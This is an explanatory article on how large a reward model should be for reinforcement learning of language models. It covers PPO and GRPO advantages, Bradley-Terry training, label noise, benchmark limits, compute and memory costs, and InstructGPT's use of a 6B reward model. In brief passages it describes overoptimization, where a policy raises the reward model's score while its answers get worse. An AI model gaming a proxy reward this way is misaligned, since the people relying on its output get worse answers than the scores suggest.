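# Choosing the size of a reward model for reinforcement learning

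## What a reward model does during reinforcement learning

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can often score arithmetic or computer code by checking the final answer or running tests. No such program can judge whether an essay argues its point well, so for tasks like this developers use a reward model, a second language model that has learned from human or machine judgments which answers are better. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score.

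Developers are free to choose the size of a reward model, and their choices have varied widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to models that respond in a single pass, gives a range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters and says that larger reward models generally handle new material better.

### From scores to updates

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) divides the training loop into generation, assessment and training. In generation, the policy (the language model being trained) takes a batch of prompts and writes one or more answers to each, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. These answers are called rollouts. In assessment, the reward model scores every finished rollout. The reward model's own parameters normally stay frozen throughout, so that the policy has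 a fixed target. The training stage converts the scores into advantages, which express how much better or worse each rollout did than expected, and updates the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. The updated policy then writes the next batch of rollouts.

The conversion matters because the same raw score might be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. The score also arrives only at the end of an answer, which may be hundreds of tokens long. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a sequence of decisions, each of which picks the next token given the prompt and everything written so far. A training algorithm has to spread the one score over all of these decisions. The two algorithms that matter most for what follows differ mainly in how they estimate the expected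 score.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, and other researchers later carried it over to language models. PPO trains a value function (also called the critic) alongside the policy. This is a model that predicts, from a partial answer, the reward still to come. In the simplest version, without discounting or smoothing, the advantage of token $t$ is the reward that actually followed minus the prediction:

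$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k - V(x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $V$ is the value function. If $V$ predicts 1.5 and the rollout ends with a reward of 2.0, the advantage at token $t$ is +0.5.

PPO also limits how much one update can change the policy. It divides each token's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout, and clips this ratio, typically to within 20 percent of 1. Once a good token has become 20 percent more probable, raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues' runs averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

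Clipping restrains single steps, but many small steps can still carry the policy a long way. For language models the usual recipe therefore adds a penalty to the reward:

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[t = T]\, R(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The reward model's score $R(x,y)$ is added only at the last token $T$. The second term applies at every token and compares the current policy $\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before RL. The log ratio, summed over each rollout and averaged over many rollouts, estimates the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a token that has become twice as probable lowers the reward by about 0.035. The penalty is there because the score is only a proxy for quality, and a policy that trains against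 it for too long can raise the score while its answers get worse (overoptimization).

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which does without the value function. PPO's value function is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's own runs) and compares each with the rest:

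$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token of rollout $i$ gets the same advantage, and the KL penalty moves from the reward to the loss. According to Besta and colleagues, recent reasoning systems often use GRPO-style training because it saves memory, although PPO assigns credit to individual tokens more accurately.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters for reward-model size because it means small score differences, including noise, can affect the policy as much as large ones. Four rollouts with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four rollouts with scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 get exactly the same advantages, because GRPO uses only each score's relative position within the group.

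### How a language model becomes a reward model

A language model's last layer normally converts the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace that layer with a small linear one that has a single output. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still gives it as the default. Because the new layer is tiny, nearly everything the reward model can do comes from the pretrained network underneath.

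The network processes the prompt and answer in one pass and produces a number at every position. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as keeping the number at the final token and discarding the rest. Because this kind of model, called a scalar model, generates no text, scoring an answer takes much less compute than writing one. A generative reward model writes out its verdict, sometimes after a chain of reasoning, so it needs many passes instead of one.

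Training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns two scores into a predicted preference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the answer that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. Because it depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0.

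The formula converts the gap between two answers' scores into a predicted probability that labelers will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The probability is 95 percent for a gap of 3 and 73 percent for a gap of 1. For a fine distinction, such as a gap of 0.1, it is 52.5 percent, barely better than a coin toss.

Fine distinctions between answers are hard to learn, whatever the network. Establishing from labels alone that one answer beats another, with a result two standard errors from a tie, takes about 19 labels if the true preference is 73 percent and about 1,600 if it is 52.5 percent. Close pairs also affect the loss much less. If a reward model has the size of the gap right but the order wrong, the mistake adds roughly ninety times as much expected loss at a gap of 1 as at a gap of 0.1. Training does keep working on close pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out that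 the gradient, the signal that changes the parameters, fades once the model separates a pair confidently. The guide calls the gradient largest for pairs with similar scores, but it is larger still for pairs in the wrong order. Even so, a reward model can reach a respectable loss on the easy pairs while ordering the close ones little better than chance.

### Capacity, and what limits it besides size

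For choosing a reward model, it is more useful to define capacity as the ability to rank answers that differ little in quality, including answers unlike those in its training data, than to use the common definition, parameter count. Reinforcement learning requires both abilities. Rollouts for one prompt come from the same policy at the same moment, so they will often be closer in quality than the good and bad answers in a preference dataset. The policy also keeps changing, so its answers become less like the ones labelers compared, or out-of-distribution. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that because feedback is limited, reward models are inherently prone to scoring unfamiliar inputs wrongly. DeepSeek responded to this problem in *DeepSeekMath* by continuing to train the reward model on new rollouts between rounds of RL, with 10 percent older data mixed in.

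Researchers usually measure a reward model by its static accuracy, the share of a fixed set of answer pairs that it orders correctly. The first widely used test, RewardBench, has 2,985 prompts with two answers each, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Guessing scores 50 percent. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original.

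The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 comes close to measuring capacity as defined above. Its prompts have several equally good answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if every correct answer outscores every wrong one and the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Giving "red" and "green" different scores is also an error, and it does harm under GRPO.

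Malik and colleagues also trained reward models of their own. Two of them start from the 8B and 70B versions of the same model, Llama 3.1 Instruct (B stands for billion parameters):

| RewardBench 2 domain | 8B reward model | 70B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 44.4 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 61.7 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 90.7 | 86.5 |
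| Ties | 76.4 | 88.3 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.1 |

The larger model has nearly nine times the parameters and scored 3.3 points higher on average. It did better on factuality, mathematics and Ties, where knowledge or calibration plausibly matters most, and slightly worse elsewhere. Some of this is noise, since the difference in precise instruction following amounts to four prompts out of 160, and Ties has only 102 prompts. The team also varied training settings and data across its models, so size may not be the only difference between these two.

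The same experiments show that parameter count alone can be misleading. In mathematics, reward models built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model with strong mathematical training, beat those built from 70B Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B have the same parameter count and a common ancestor, but they produced reward models of different strength because their developers had trained them differently after pretraining. Preference data also mattered. One collection helped most with safety and focus, another helped most with factuality, and combining them worked better on average than using either alone for every starting model.

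Label noise also limits a reward model's accuracy, and adding parameters doesn't remove it. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers from the training group with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6 percent. If labelers choose independently, with fixed probabilities for each pair, then 72.6 percent agreement means that even a perfect model could reach only somewhere between 73 and 84 percent accuracy. The limit is 73 percent if labelers always agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and 84 percent if every pair is equally contested. So a reward model stuck at 72 percent might be too small, or it might have learned nearly everything the labels contain. Careful annotation only partly helps. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20 percent of the labels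 in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical reasoning steps labeled by well-trained annotators, are wrong.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark is an imperfect guide to how well it works in RL. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the answer that each model picked out of 16 candidates. When they ran PPO with 17 reward models, the relationship with benchmark scores was much weaker. Low-scoring reward models trained weak policies, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained policies of about the same quality. Some top scorers did badly because they started from a different model than the policy had. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a negative correlation between scores on the first RewardBench and RL results among top reward models. Some minimum accuracy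 seems necessary, but beyond it, a few more benchmark points are a weak reason to choose a bigger reward model.

### Scoring inside the loop

During RL, a reward model has to score newly generated answers inside the training loop, whereas a developer using one to filter a dataset can let it run overnight. In a synchronous system, as *DORA* (2026) describes it, a training step cannot begin until every rollout of the previous step is complete. The update also needs the scores, so a slow reward model can leave the hardware that trains the policy idle. Asynchronous systems let generation and training overlap, but they train on rollouts from older versions of the policy. Most large-scale RL for language models remains synchronous, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

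The wait for scores can be short. *RollPacker* (2025) reports one workload, with a language model as judge, in which scoring took 7 percent of the time and generating the rollouts took 71 percent. The share depends on the size of the reward model and on whether it generates text. A reward model that has to stay in memory takes up space even when idle.

A larger reward model should therefore be judged by its effect on whole training runs. The policy should improve on some measure other than the reward model's own score, because it was trained to raise that score. It also matters whether the larger model makes training more stable, so that fewer runs collapse or drift into producing nonsense that scores highly. These gains have to justify the memory, computation and waiting time that the larger model adds to every step, since the same budget could pay for more preference labels or a longer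 run.

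## What scoring costs in one training step

The number of operations needed for scoring is easier to estimate than memory use or waiting time, because it depends mainly on how many parameters the reward model has and how many tokens it reads. Memory use and waiting time also depend on the rest of the training system, so a reward model with an acceptable operation count can still delay a run.

### Counting operations

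A dense language model uses every parameter for every token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass (the computation from input to output) takes about $2N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, since the network has to compute gradients for its intermediate results as well as for its parameters. An update therefore takes about

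$$2N + 4N = 6N$$

operations per token. These figures leave out attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, and its cost grows with the length of the text. In Besta and colleagues' fuller formula, attention adds about 7 percent to the forward pass of an 8B model at 4,000 tokens and about 50 percent at 32,000, assuming 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

Suppose an 8B policy generates 4,000 tokens per rollout, with 3,200 tokens of reasoning followed by an 800-token answer. The reward model doesn't process the reasoning. This example ignores the prompt.

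| Work for one rollout | Calculation | Trillion operations |
|---|---|---|
| Generating it | 2 × 8 billion × 4,000 | 64 |
| Updating the policy on it | 6 × 8 billion × 4,000 | 192 |
| Scoring with a 7B reward model | 2 × 7 billion × 800 | 11 |
| Scoring with a 72B reward model | 2 × 72 billion × 800 | 115 |

Scoring takes 4 percent of all operations with the 7B reward model and 31 percent with the 72B model. This tenfold increase in reward-model size raises the total operations in the step by 39 percent. The real percentage increase would be a little smaller, because this count omits the forward pass through the reference model that a KL penalty requires (another 64 trillion operations) and the operations for PPO's value function.

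Scoring's share of the operations in a step depends heavily on how much of the rollout the reward model processes. If the policy generates 800 tokens with no reasoning and the reward model processes all of them, scoring takes 18 percent of the operations with the 7B model and 69 percent with the 72B model. If the policy generates 4,000 tokens and the reward model processes all of them, the 72B model needs 576 trillion operations, more than twice as many as generation and the update together. A large reward model takes a relatively small share of the operations only when the policy generates long reasoning that the reward model does not process.

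At a fixed precision, the memory for a model's weights depends only on its parameter count. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the 7B model takes up 14 GB and the 72B model 144 GB. Nvidia's H200, a data-center GPU, has 141 GB, so the 72B model wouldn't fit on one even with nothing else in memory. Training needs far more memory per parameter than scoring because the optimizer stores several extra numbers for each one. At 16 bytes per parameter, a common figure, the 8B policy needs 128 GB during training before counting intermediate results, which is still less than the frozen 72B reward model takes up.

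### Why operations don't translate into time

Generation usually takes several times longer than the update, even though it needs only a third as many operations. The policy can't start on a token until it has generated the one before, so a 4,000-token rollout needs about 4,000 forward passes in a row. On every pass, the GPU has to fetch all the policy's weights from memory, 16 GB in this example, and then does very little arithmetic with them. A reward model scores text that already exists, so it can process all 800 tokens of an answer in one parallel pass, and the GPU fetches its weights only once.

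For a single rollout, scoring with the 7B model takes about a sixth of the operations of generation but less than a thousandth of the time. These estimates assume a GPU that performs 1,000 trillion operations and reads 3.35 terabytes each second, roughly the peak figures for Nvidia's H100. Generating the rollout takes 0.06 seconds of arithmetic and 19 seconds of reading weights, while scoring it takes 0.011 seconds of arithmetic and 0.004 seconds of reading weights.

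Generating many answers together narrows the gap, because one fetch of the weights serves all of them. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for speeding up generation, reports 1,453 tokens per second on a GPU instance with 24 answers in progress and 103 tokens per second on one with a single answer left. Answers finish at different times, so the hardware works at the slow end of this range toward the end of every step. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of overlapping the stages of PPO training, reports GPU utilization below 40 percent during generation on three types of GPU. The paper describes scoring and training as relatively compute-intensive.

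Memory also limits how many rollouts a GPU can generate at once. The policy keeps a cache of intermediate results for each unfinished rollout so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text at every token. By Besta and colleagues' formula, the cache for the 8B policy reaches about 2 GB per rollout at 4,000 tokens, although many newer models shrink it severalfold by sharing parts of it. Reward-model weights on the same GPUs leave less room for these caches. A 72B reward model takes up 130 GB more than a 7B one, enough space for about 60 such caches, so a large reward model can slow generation even while idle.

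### Measured shares of a step

Generation is the longest stage in most published timings, but few of them measure scoring separately. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) cite a 2023 measurement by Xiao and colleagues on DeepSpeed-Chat, an early system for this kind of training. Generation took more than 85 percent of the step and the update about 10 percent, which leaves at most about 5 percent for scoring and everything else. Wang and colleagues put generation above 68 percent, but they count the reward model, the value function and the reference model as one stage.

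Generation's share of a training step varies with the length of the answers. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, list earlier results from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. In their own runs, the share was 49 percent for fairly short answers and 58 percent for a version with long chains of reasoning. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that computing rewards in its first RL stage took about 11 seconds (0.003 hours) in total over 150 steps. In the second stage, with much longer outputs, generation took 81 percent of the step for an 8B model and 87 percent for a 30B mixture-of-experts model.

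A few sources report scoring separately from the other stages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts reward scoring at 5 to 8 seconds of a 50-to-75-second PPO step for a 70B model on 64 GPUs. It gives ranges for every stage, so its figures are better read as planning estimates than as timings of one run. *RELACE* (2026) reports a measurement averaged over 200 iterations. Its scorer estimates how much an agent's past actions contributed to the outcome, so it isn't a reward model, but like one it runs a forward pass over existing text. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), a 32B language model grades a 7B policy's answers against a list of criteria and writes out each verdict. The comparison also includes figures from *RollPacker*.

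| Source | What does the scoring | Generation | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Reward model, one pass | about 60% | about 10% |
| *RELACE* | Forward pass over past actions | 57% | 8% |
| *RollPacker* | Language model as judge | 71% | 7% |
| *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* | 32B grader, generated verdicts | 35% | 52% |

The last row is so different because of the number of verdicts. Each step had 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each and an average of 11.5 criteria per prompt, so the grader had to produce 5,888 separate verdicts. For a scorer that makes one pass over each rollout, it seems reasonable to expect scoring to take about a tenth of the step.

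None of these timings compares scalar reward models of different sizes, so the scoring time for a larger one has to be estimated by scaling with parameter count. If a 7B reward model takes 8 seconds of a 100-second step, a 72B model on the same hardware would take about 82 seconds, lengthening the step to 174 seconds. Ten times the hardware for scoring would bring the time back down, but the extra GPUs would make training more expensive.

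### Runtimes and padding

Scoring time depends on the software that runs the reward model as well as on the model's size. Pulipaka and colleagues timed the same reward model under four software setups. On a GPU, the median time per answer was 19 milliseconds with PyTorch's compiled mode, 27 with a purpose-built C++ engine, 57 with PyTorch's standard mode, and 63 with a web service wrapped around the standard PyTorch model. On a CPU, the C++ engine was fastest at 336 milliseconds, while the others took roughly 580 to 630. Calling the engine's underlying runtime from Python took 349 milliseconds, so the choice of language made little difference.

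Padding made an even larger difference. A GPU processes a batch of answers as one rectangular block, so software commonly adds dummy tokens to the shorter answers to make them all the same length. On the GPU, the engine scored 10 answers per second in padded batches of eight, compared with 40 per second one at a time. Grouping answers of similar length before batching raised the rate to 54 per second. On the CPU, padding cut throughput by a factor of 5 to 8. Grouping recovered most of that loss but was never faster than scoring one answer at a time.

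These experiments ran on a laptop with a 6 GB GPU and used two encoder reward models, an older type of network, with a few hundred million parameters. The runtime results may not carry over to a 7B model on a data-center GPU, where fixed software overheads make up less of each pass. The padding result should carry over better, because it follows from the lengths of the answers. In the million chatbot conversations that Wang and colleagues examined, the median answer had 378 tokens and the 95th percentile was 1,373. Padding a median answer to 1,373 tokens makes the reward model process 3.6 times as many tokens as necessary, which could reduce throughput as much as choosing a reward model three or four times as large.

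Scoring also takes longer when the reward model and the policy use different vocabularies, because the system has to turn the policy's tokens back into text before the reward model can process them. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes RL for mixture-of-experts models with hundreds of billions of parameters, reports that this conversion can account for 20 to 30 percent of total pipeline latency when there are many rollouts per prompt. Spreading the work over several CPU processes raised scoring throughput by 14 percent on average.

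### Separate servers and overlapping work

A frozen reward model needs no gradients or optimizer memory, so it doesn't have to run on the GPUs that train the policy. Besta and colleagues point out that developers can compress it, move it off the GPU between uses, make several copies, or run it as an independent service. Running it on a separate server frees memory for the policy, but the server's GPUs sit idle until rollouts arrive.

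In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, the policy ran on one machine with eight GPUs and the grader ran on another. Generation took 40 seconds, scoring 60 and the update 15, so each machine was idle for about half of the 115-second step. Scoring roughly doubled the length of the step and, if the two machines were alike, roughly quadrupled its GPU time, since twice as many GPUs were reserved for twice as long. Several training jobs can share a grading server to reduce its idle time. Gholipour and colleagues report that DistRS, a shared service that evaluates GPU programs written during RL, cut the resources needed for rewards by a factor of 3.8.

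Asynchronous scoring attacks the waiting itself. Rollouts finish at different times, and nothing prevents the reward model from scoring the early ones while the policy is still writing the others. If the two stages overlap perfectly, the length of a step becomes

$$T_{\text{step}} = \max(T_{\text{generation}}, T_{\text{scoring}}) + T_{\text{update}}$$

Scoring then adds no time until it takes longer than generation, except that the last rollout to finish always has to wait for its own score. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* calculates that with the 60-second grader, the step would shrink from 115 seconds to 75. *Each Prompt Matters* measured a cut of about 85 percent in the time spent in the reward stage after switching from waiting for every rollout to scoring each one as soon as it was complete.

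Yan and colleagues sent unfinished answers to the reward model in pieces. The reward model processes each piece while the policy writes the next, and it computes the score only when the answer is complete, so the score should not change. Pieces of about 500 tokens worked best, because smaller ones added switching overhead and larger ones left less work to overlap.

Their results also suggest how much time scoring had been taking. They gave one GPU to a 7B reward model and seven to generation and training. Overlapping the scoring with other work shortened a run with a 7B policy from 4,200 minutes to 3,500, a reduction of 17 percent. With a 3B policy, the run fell from 13,000 minutes to 10,000, or 23 percent. If the overlap explains the whole reduction, the policy's GPUs had been idle during scoring for at least a sixth of the first run and nearly a quarter of the second. One would expect a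 larger share when the reward model is bigger than the policy, although the two runs used different GPUs.

Scoring current rollouts in parallel with other work doesn't change the training data, but asynchronous training does, because it uses rollouts from older versions of the policy. Yan and colleagues found that rollouts from a policy five versions old slowed learning and made the final policy worse.

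A system can also avoid mixing fast and slow scorers in the same batch. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Nvidia's models on one type of task after another, partly because checking mathematics by rule is orders of magnitude faster than running code to test it. During the mathematics stage, the policy can update without waiting for code tests. A slow reward model would delay a mixed batch in the same way that code tests do.

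### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The number of operations depends on the active parameters, which are the ones a single token uses. Memory depends on the total parameters, because the next token may be sent to any expert. A reward model of this type can therefore take up a lot of memory but need little computation to score a response.

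*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* replaced the dense 32B grader with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. The new grader's weights take up nearly as much memory, 60 GB against 64, but it needs about a tenth of the operations per token. Scoring time fell by a factor of 3.3, from 60 seconds to 18. The tokens in a large batch together use most of the experts, so the time spent reading weights probably offset the rest of the theoretical saving.

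The replacement grader took less compute but trained a worse policy. On HealthBench-500, a test of medical answers, the policy started at 23.4 and reached 56.4 with the dense grader but only 48.9 with the replacement. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* describes the loss as slight, but it is almost a quarter of the gain from RL. The two graders agreed with human experts almost equally well despite the gap between their policies, scoring 0.76 for the dense model and 0.74 for the replacement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A much larger mixture-of-experts grader, with 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active, produced a policy that scored 56.6. It needs fewer operations per token than the dense 32B model but about seven times the memory, or 470 GB at 16 bits. Neither the total nor the active parameter count would have predicted all of these results, so a developer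 who wants a mixture-of-experts reward model has to test the particular model.

### Which cost is the binding one

Memory usually runs out first when the reward model shares GPUs with the policy and the rollouts are long, which forces the system to generate fewer rollouts at a time. Storing the reward model at 8 bits, an optimization listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, reduces the 72B model from 144 GB to 72 GB. Rounding the weights can change the scores slightly, and GRPO can turn slight differences into large advantages, so it would be prudent to check that the 8-bit model still ranks answers with similar scores in the same order.

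Computation becomes the limit when the reward model has plenty of memory and always has rollouts to score. This is most likely when the policy generates short answers without separate reasoning, or when the reward model has to process the reasoning too. Overlapping generation and scoring can't remove this limit, because scoring takes longer than generation even when it runs without pause. The remaining options are to add GPUs or to use a reward model that is smaller or has fewer active parameters.

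Waiting time is the problem when most of the GPUs sit idle while a few do the scoring, as in Yan and colleagues' setup, where one GPU out of eight scores. Better scheduling can reduce the wait and is worth trying before giving up a larger reward model. A scalar model several times the size of the policy might add almost nothing to the length of a step if it has its own GPUs and its scoring overlaps enough with the rest of the step.

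A step that uses more compute can still be worthwhile if training needs fewer steps. To make up for 39 percent more operations per step, the 72B reward model in the worked example would have to bring the policy to the same quality in 28 percent fewer steps, or to a higher quality than training with the 7B model could ever reach.

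## InstructGPT: a 6B reward model for a 175B policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early case of a reward model much smaller than its policy. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 policies with 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, and used the same 6B reward model for all three. In OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained summarization policies with 1.3B and 6.7B parameters, each with a reward model and a value function of the same size as the policy. Matching the sizes in InstructGPT would have required a 175B reward model for the largest policy.

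### What OpenAI measured and what it only stated

The InstructGPT paper gives two reasons for staying at 6B. The smaller model saved a lot of computation, and training at 175B could be unstable, which made the resulting reward model a worse starting point for PPO's value function. Appendix C adds that the 175B reward models "had the potential to achieve lower validation loss", so they might have predicted unseen labels better. In preliminary experiments, though, the 6B models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and "led to equally strong PPO models". Using the same reward model for all policies also made it easier to isolate the effect of policy size.

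The paper gives no figures for any of these comparisons. It omits the 175B reward models' losses, the number of failed runs and human ratings of policies trained with those models. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's statement that the policies were equally strong, which is the claim that matters most for choosing a size.

The 6B model is better documented. Its learning rate was 9 × 10⁻⁶, and changes of up to 50 percent made little difference, but its validation loss quickly got worse with several passes over the data. Labelers preferred the finished 175B InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time over those of the original 175B GPT-3, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Part of that gain came from supervised training before RL, but the RL stage improved the ratings further. A 6B reward model can evidently improve a policy 29 times its size, though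 a 175B one might have improved it more.

### How an unstable reward model becomes a bad critic

Ouyang and colleagues initialized the value function as a copy of the reward model, as the 2020 project had done. The two models share an architecture and output a single number, and the reward model has already learned what raises the score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of the summarization work, describes the trained value function as effectively a per-token reward model and notes that this initialization can greatly improve the first policy updates.

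A bad value estimate can reverse an update. Suppose a rollout earns a reward of 2.0, and an accurate value function would have predicted 1.5 at some token. The advantage is +0.5, so the update makes the token more probable. If the value function predicts 3.0 instead, the advantage is −1.0, and the update makes the token less probable even though the answer was better than expected. Clipping removes the incentive to lower the token's probability by more than a fifth, but this limit resets with the next batch of rollouts. Training also moves the value function's prediction from 3.0 toward 2.0, which shrinks the error, but the policy changes in the meantime.

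In this simplest version of PPO, the value function's error acts as noise. It shifts the advantage of every possible next token by the same amount, so the wrong updates cancel out over many rollouts. Each InstructGPT update averaged over only 64 rollouts, so a lot of noise remains when the value function is far off.

Most PPO implementations also smooth the advantages by mixing in the value function's later predictions, which stops the errors from cancelling. A setting called $\lambda$ controls the mixture. At 1, the advantage uses only the actual reward, as above, and lower values rely more on the predictions. At $\lambda = 0.95$, an estimate that is too high by 1.5 still lowers that token's advantage by 1.5, but it also raises the previous token's by 0.075, the one before that by 0.071, and so on. Over a long answer, the earlier tokens wrongly gain nearly 1.5 in total. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025),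 DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, found PPO considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics problems at $\lambda = 0.95$ and close to it at 1.0. Errors in the value function could explain that difference, although the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

A reward model has a weakness as a starting critic because it is trained only on the score at the last token. In PPO on long chains of reasoning, according to *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), its scores tend to be lower at earlier positions, where the answer is less complete. A value function copied from the reward model therefore at first predicts values that are too low early in the answer, which inflates the advantages of the early tokens. Validation loss doesn't measure this problem because it also depends only on the last token, so a 175B reward model could have had a lower validation loss than the 6B one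 and still have been a worse critic.

Researchers disagree about how much the critic's starting point matters. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of open language models, compares a critic copied from the reward model with one copied from the supervised model. The first had larger losses for a few iterations, but after about 20 its losses were consistently lower and the policy earned higher rewards. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), both starting points led to similar results and differed only in early numerical stability. Training the critic before updating the policy can also remove much of the critic's initial error. The InternLM2 developers did this for 50 iterations, and *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* recommends continuing until the critic converges.

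OpenAI's stability argument therefore applies to PPO setups in which the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. PPO doesn't require this, so in principle a developer could score rollouts with the best 175B checkpoint and start the critic from a stable 6B reward model.

### The critic multiplies the cost of size

The value function needs much more compute and memory than a reward model of the same size because it is trained throughout the run. Predicting values for each rollout and then updating on it takes about $2N + 6N = 8N$ operations per token, compared with $2N$ for the frozen reward model. With the memory figures from the previous section (2 bytes per parameter for a frozen model and 16 for one in training), the two options for InstructGPT compare as follows:

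| | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, billion operations per token | 12 | 350 |
| Value function, billion operations per token | 48 | 1,400 |
| Reward model, memory | 12 GB | 350 GB |
| Value function, memory | 96 GB | 2,800 GB |

The 175B policy and its frozen reference copy together need 1,750 billion operations per token and 3,150 GB of memory. Adding the 6B reward model and value function raises both figures by about 3 percent, whereas a 175B pair would have doubled them. For the 1.3B policy, replacing the 6B pair with a 175B pair would have multiplied total operations by about 24. These estimates leave out the ordinary pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into RL, which increased the computation for the policy. Most of the extra computation and memory for a larger reward model would have come from the value function, which accounts for four fifths of the pair's operations and almost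 nine tenths of its memory.

### How much accuracy was left to gain

The 6B reward model's accuracy suggests limited but real room for improvement. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' comparisons and tested them on the fifth's. Accuracy was 72.4 percent for labelers in the training data and 69.6 percent for others. Both figures should be compared with the 72.6 percent agreement rate among the team of labelers from which the five groups were drawn. A second team had a higher agreement rate, 77.3 percent, but it didn't label any of the training data and wasn't part of the five groups.

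The reward model would need another 3 percentage points to predict an unfamiliar labeler's choices as well as a single colleague's choices do. It can exceed that level because it learns from many people's judgments, which lets it average out individual slips. The ceiling of 73 to 84 percent estimated earlier leaves 3 to 14 points to gain. A larger model might have gained some of them, but so might more labelers, since the drop from 72.4 to 69.6 percent reflects differences between people.

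OpenAI improved the 6B model considerably by changing how it arranged the training data. To collect comparisons quickly, the team had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, with each answer in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model could train on the same answer up to eight separate times in a single pass. This had much the same effect as several passes over the data, and the model overfit, fitting its training comparisons at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

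The fix was to put all the pairs from one prompt in the same update. The model then scores each of the nine answers once, the loss is averaged over the 36 pairs, and each answer contributes to only one update. This takes far less computation, and the paper reports much better validation accuracy and loss, again without giving numbers. A developer who missed the cause might have blamed the poor accuracy on the reward model's size.

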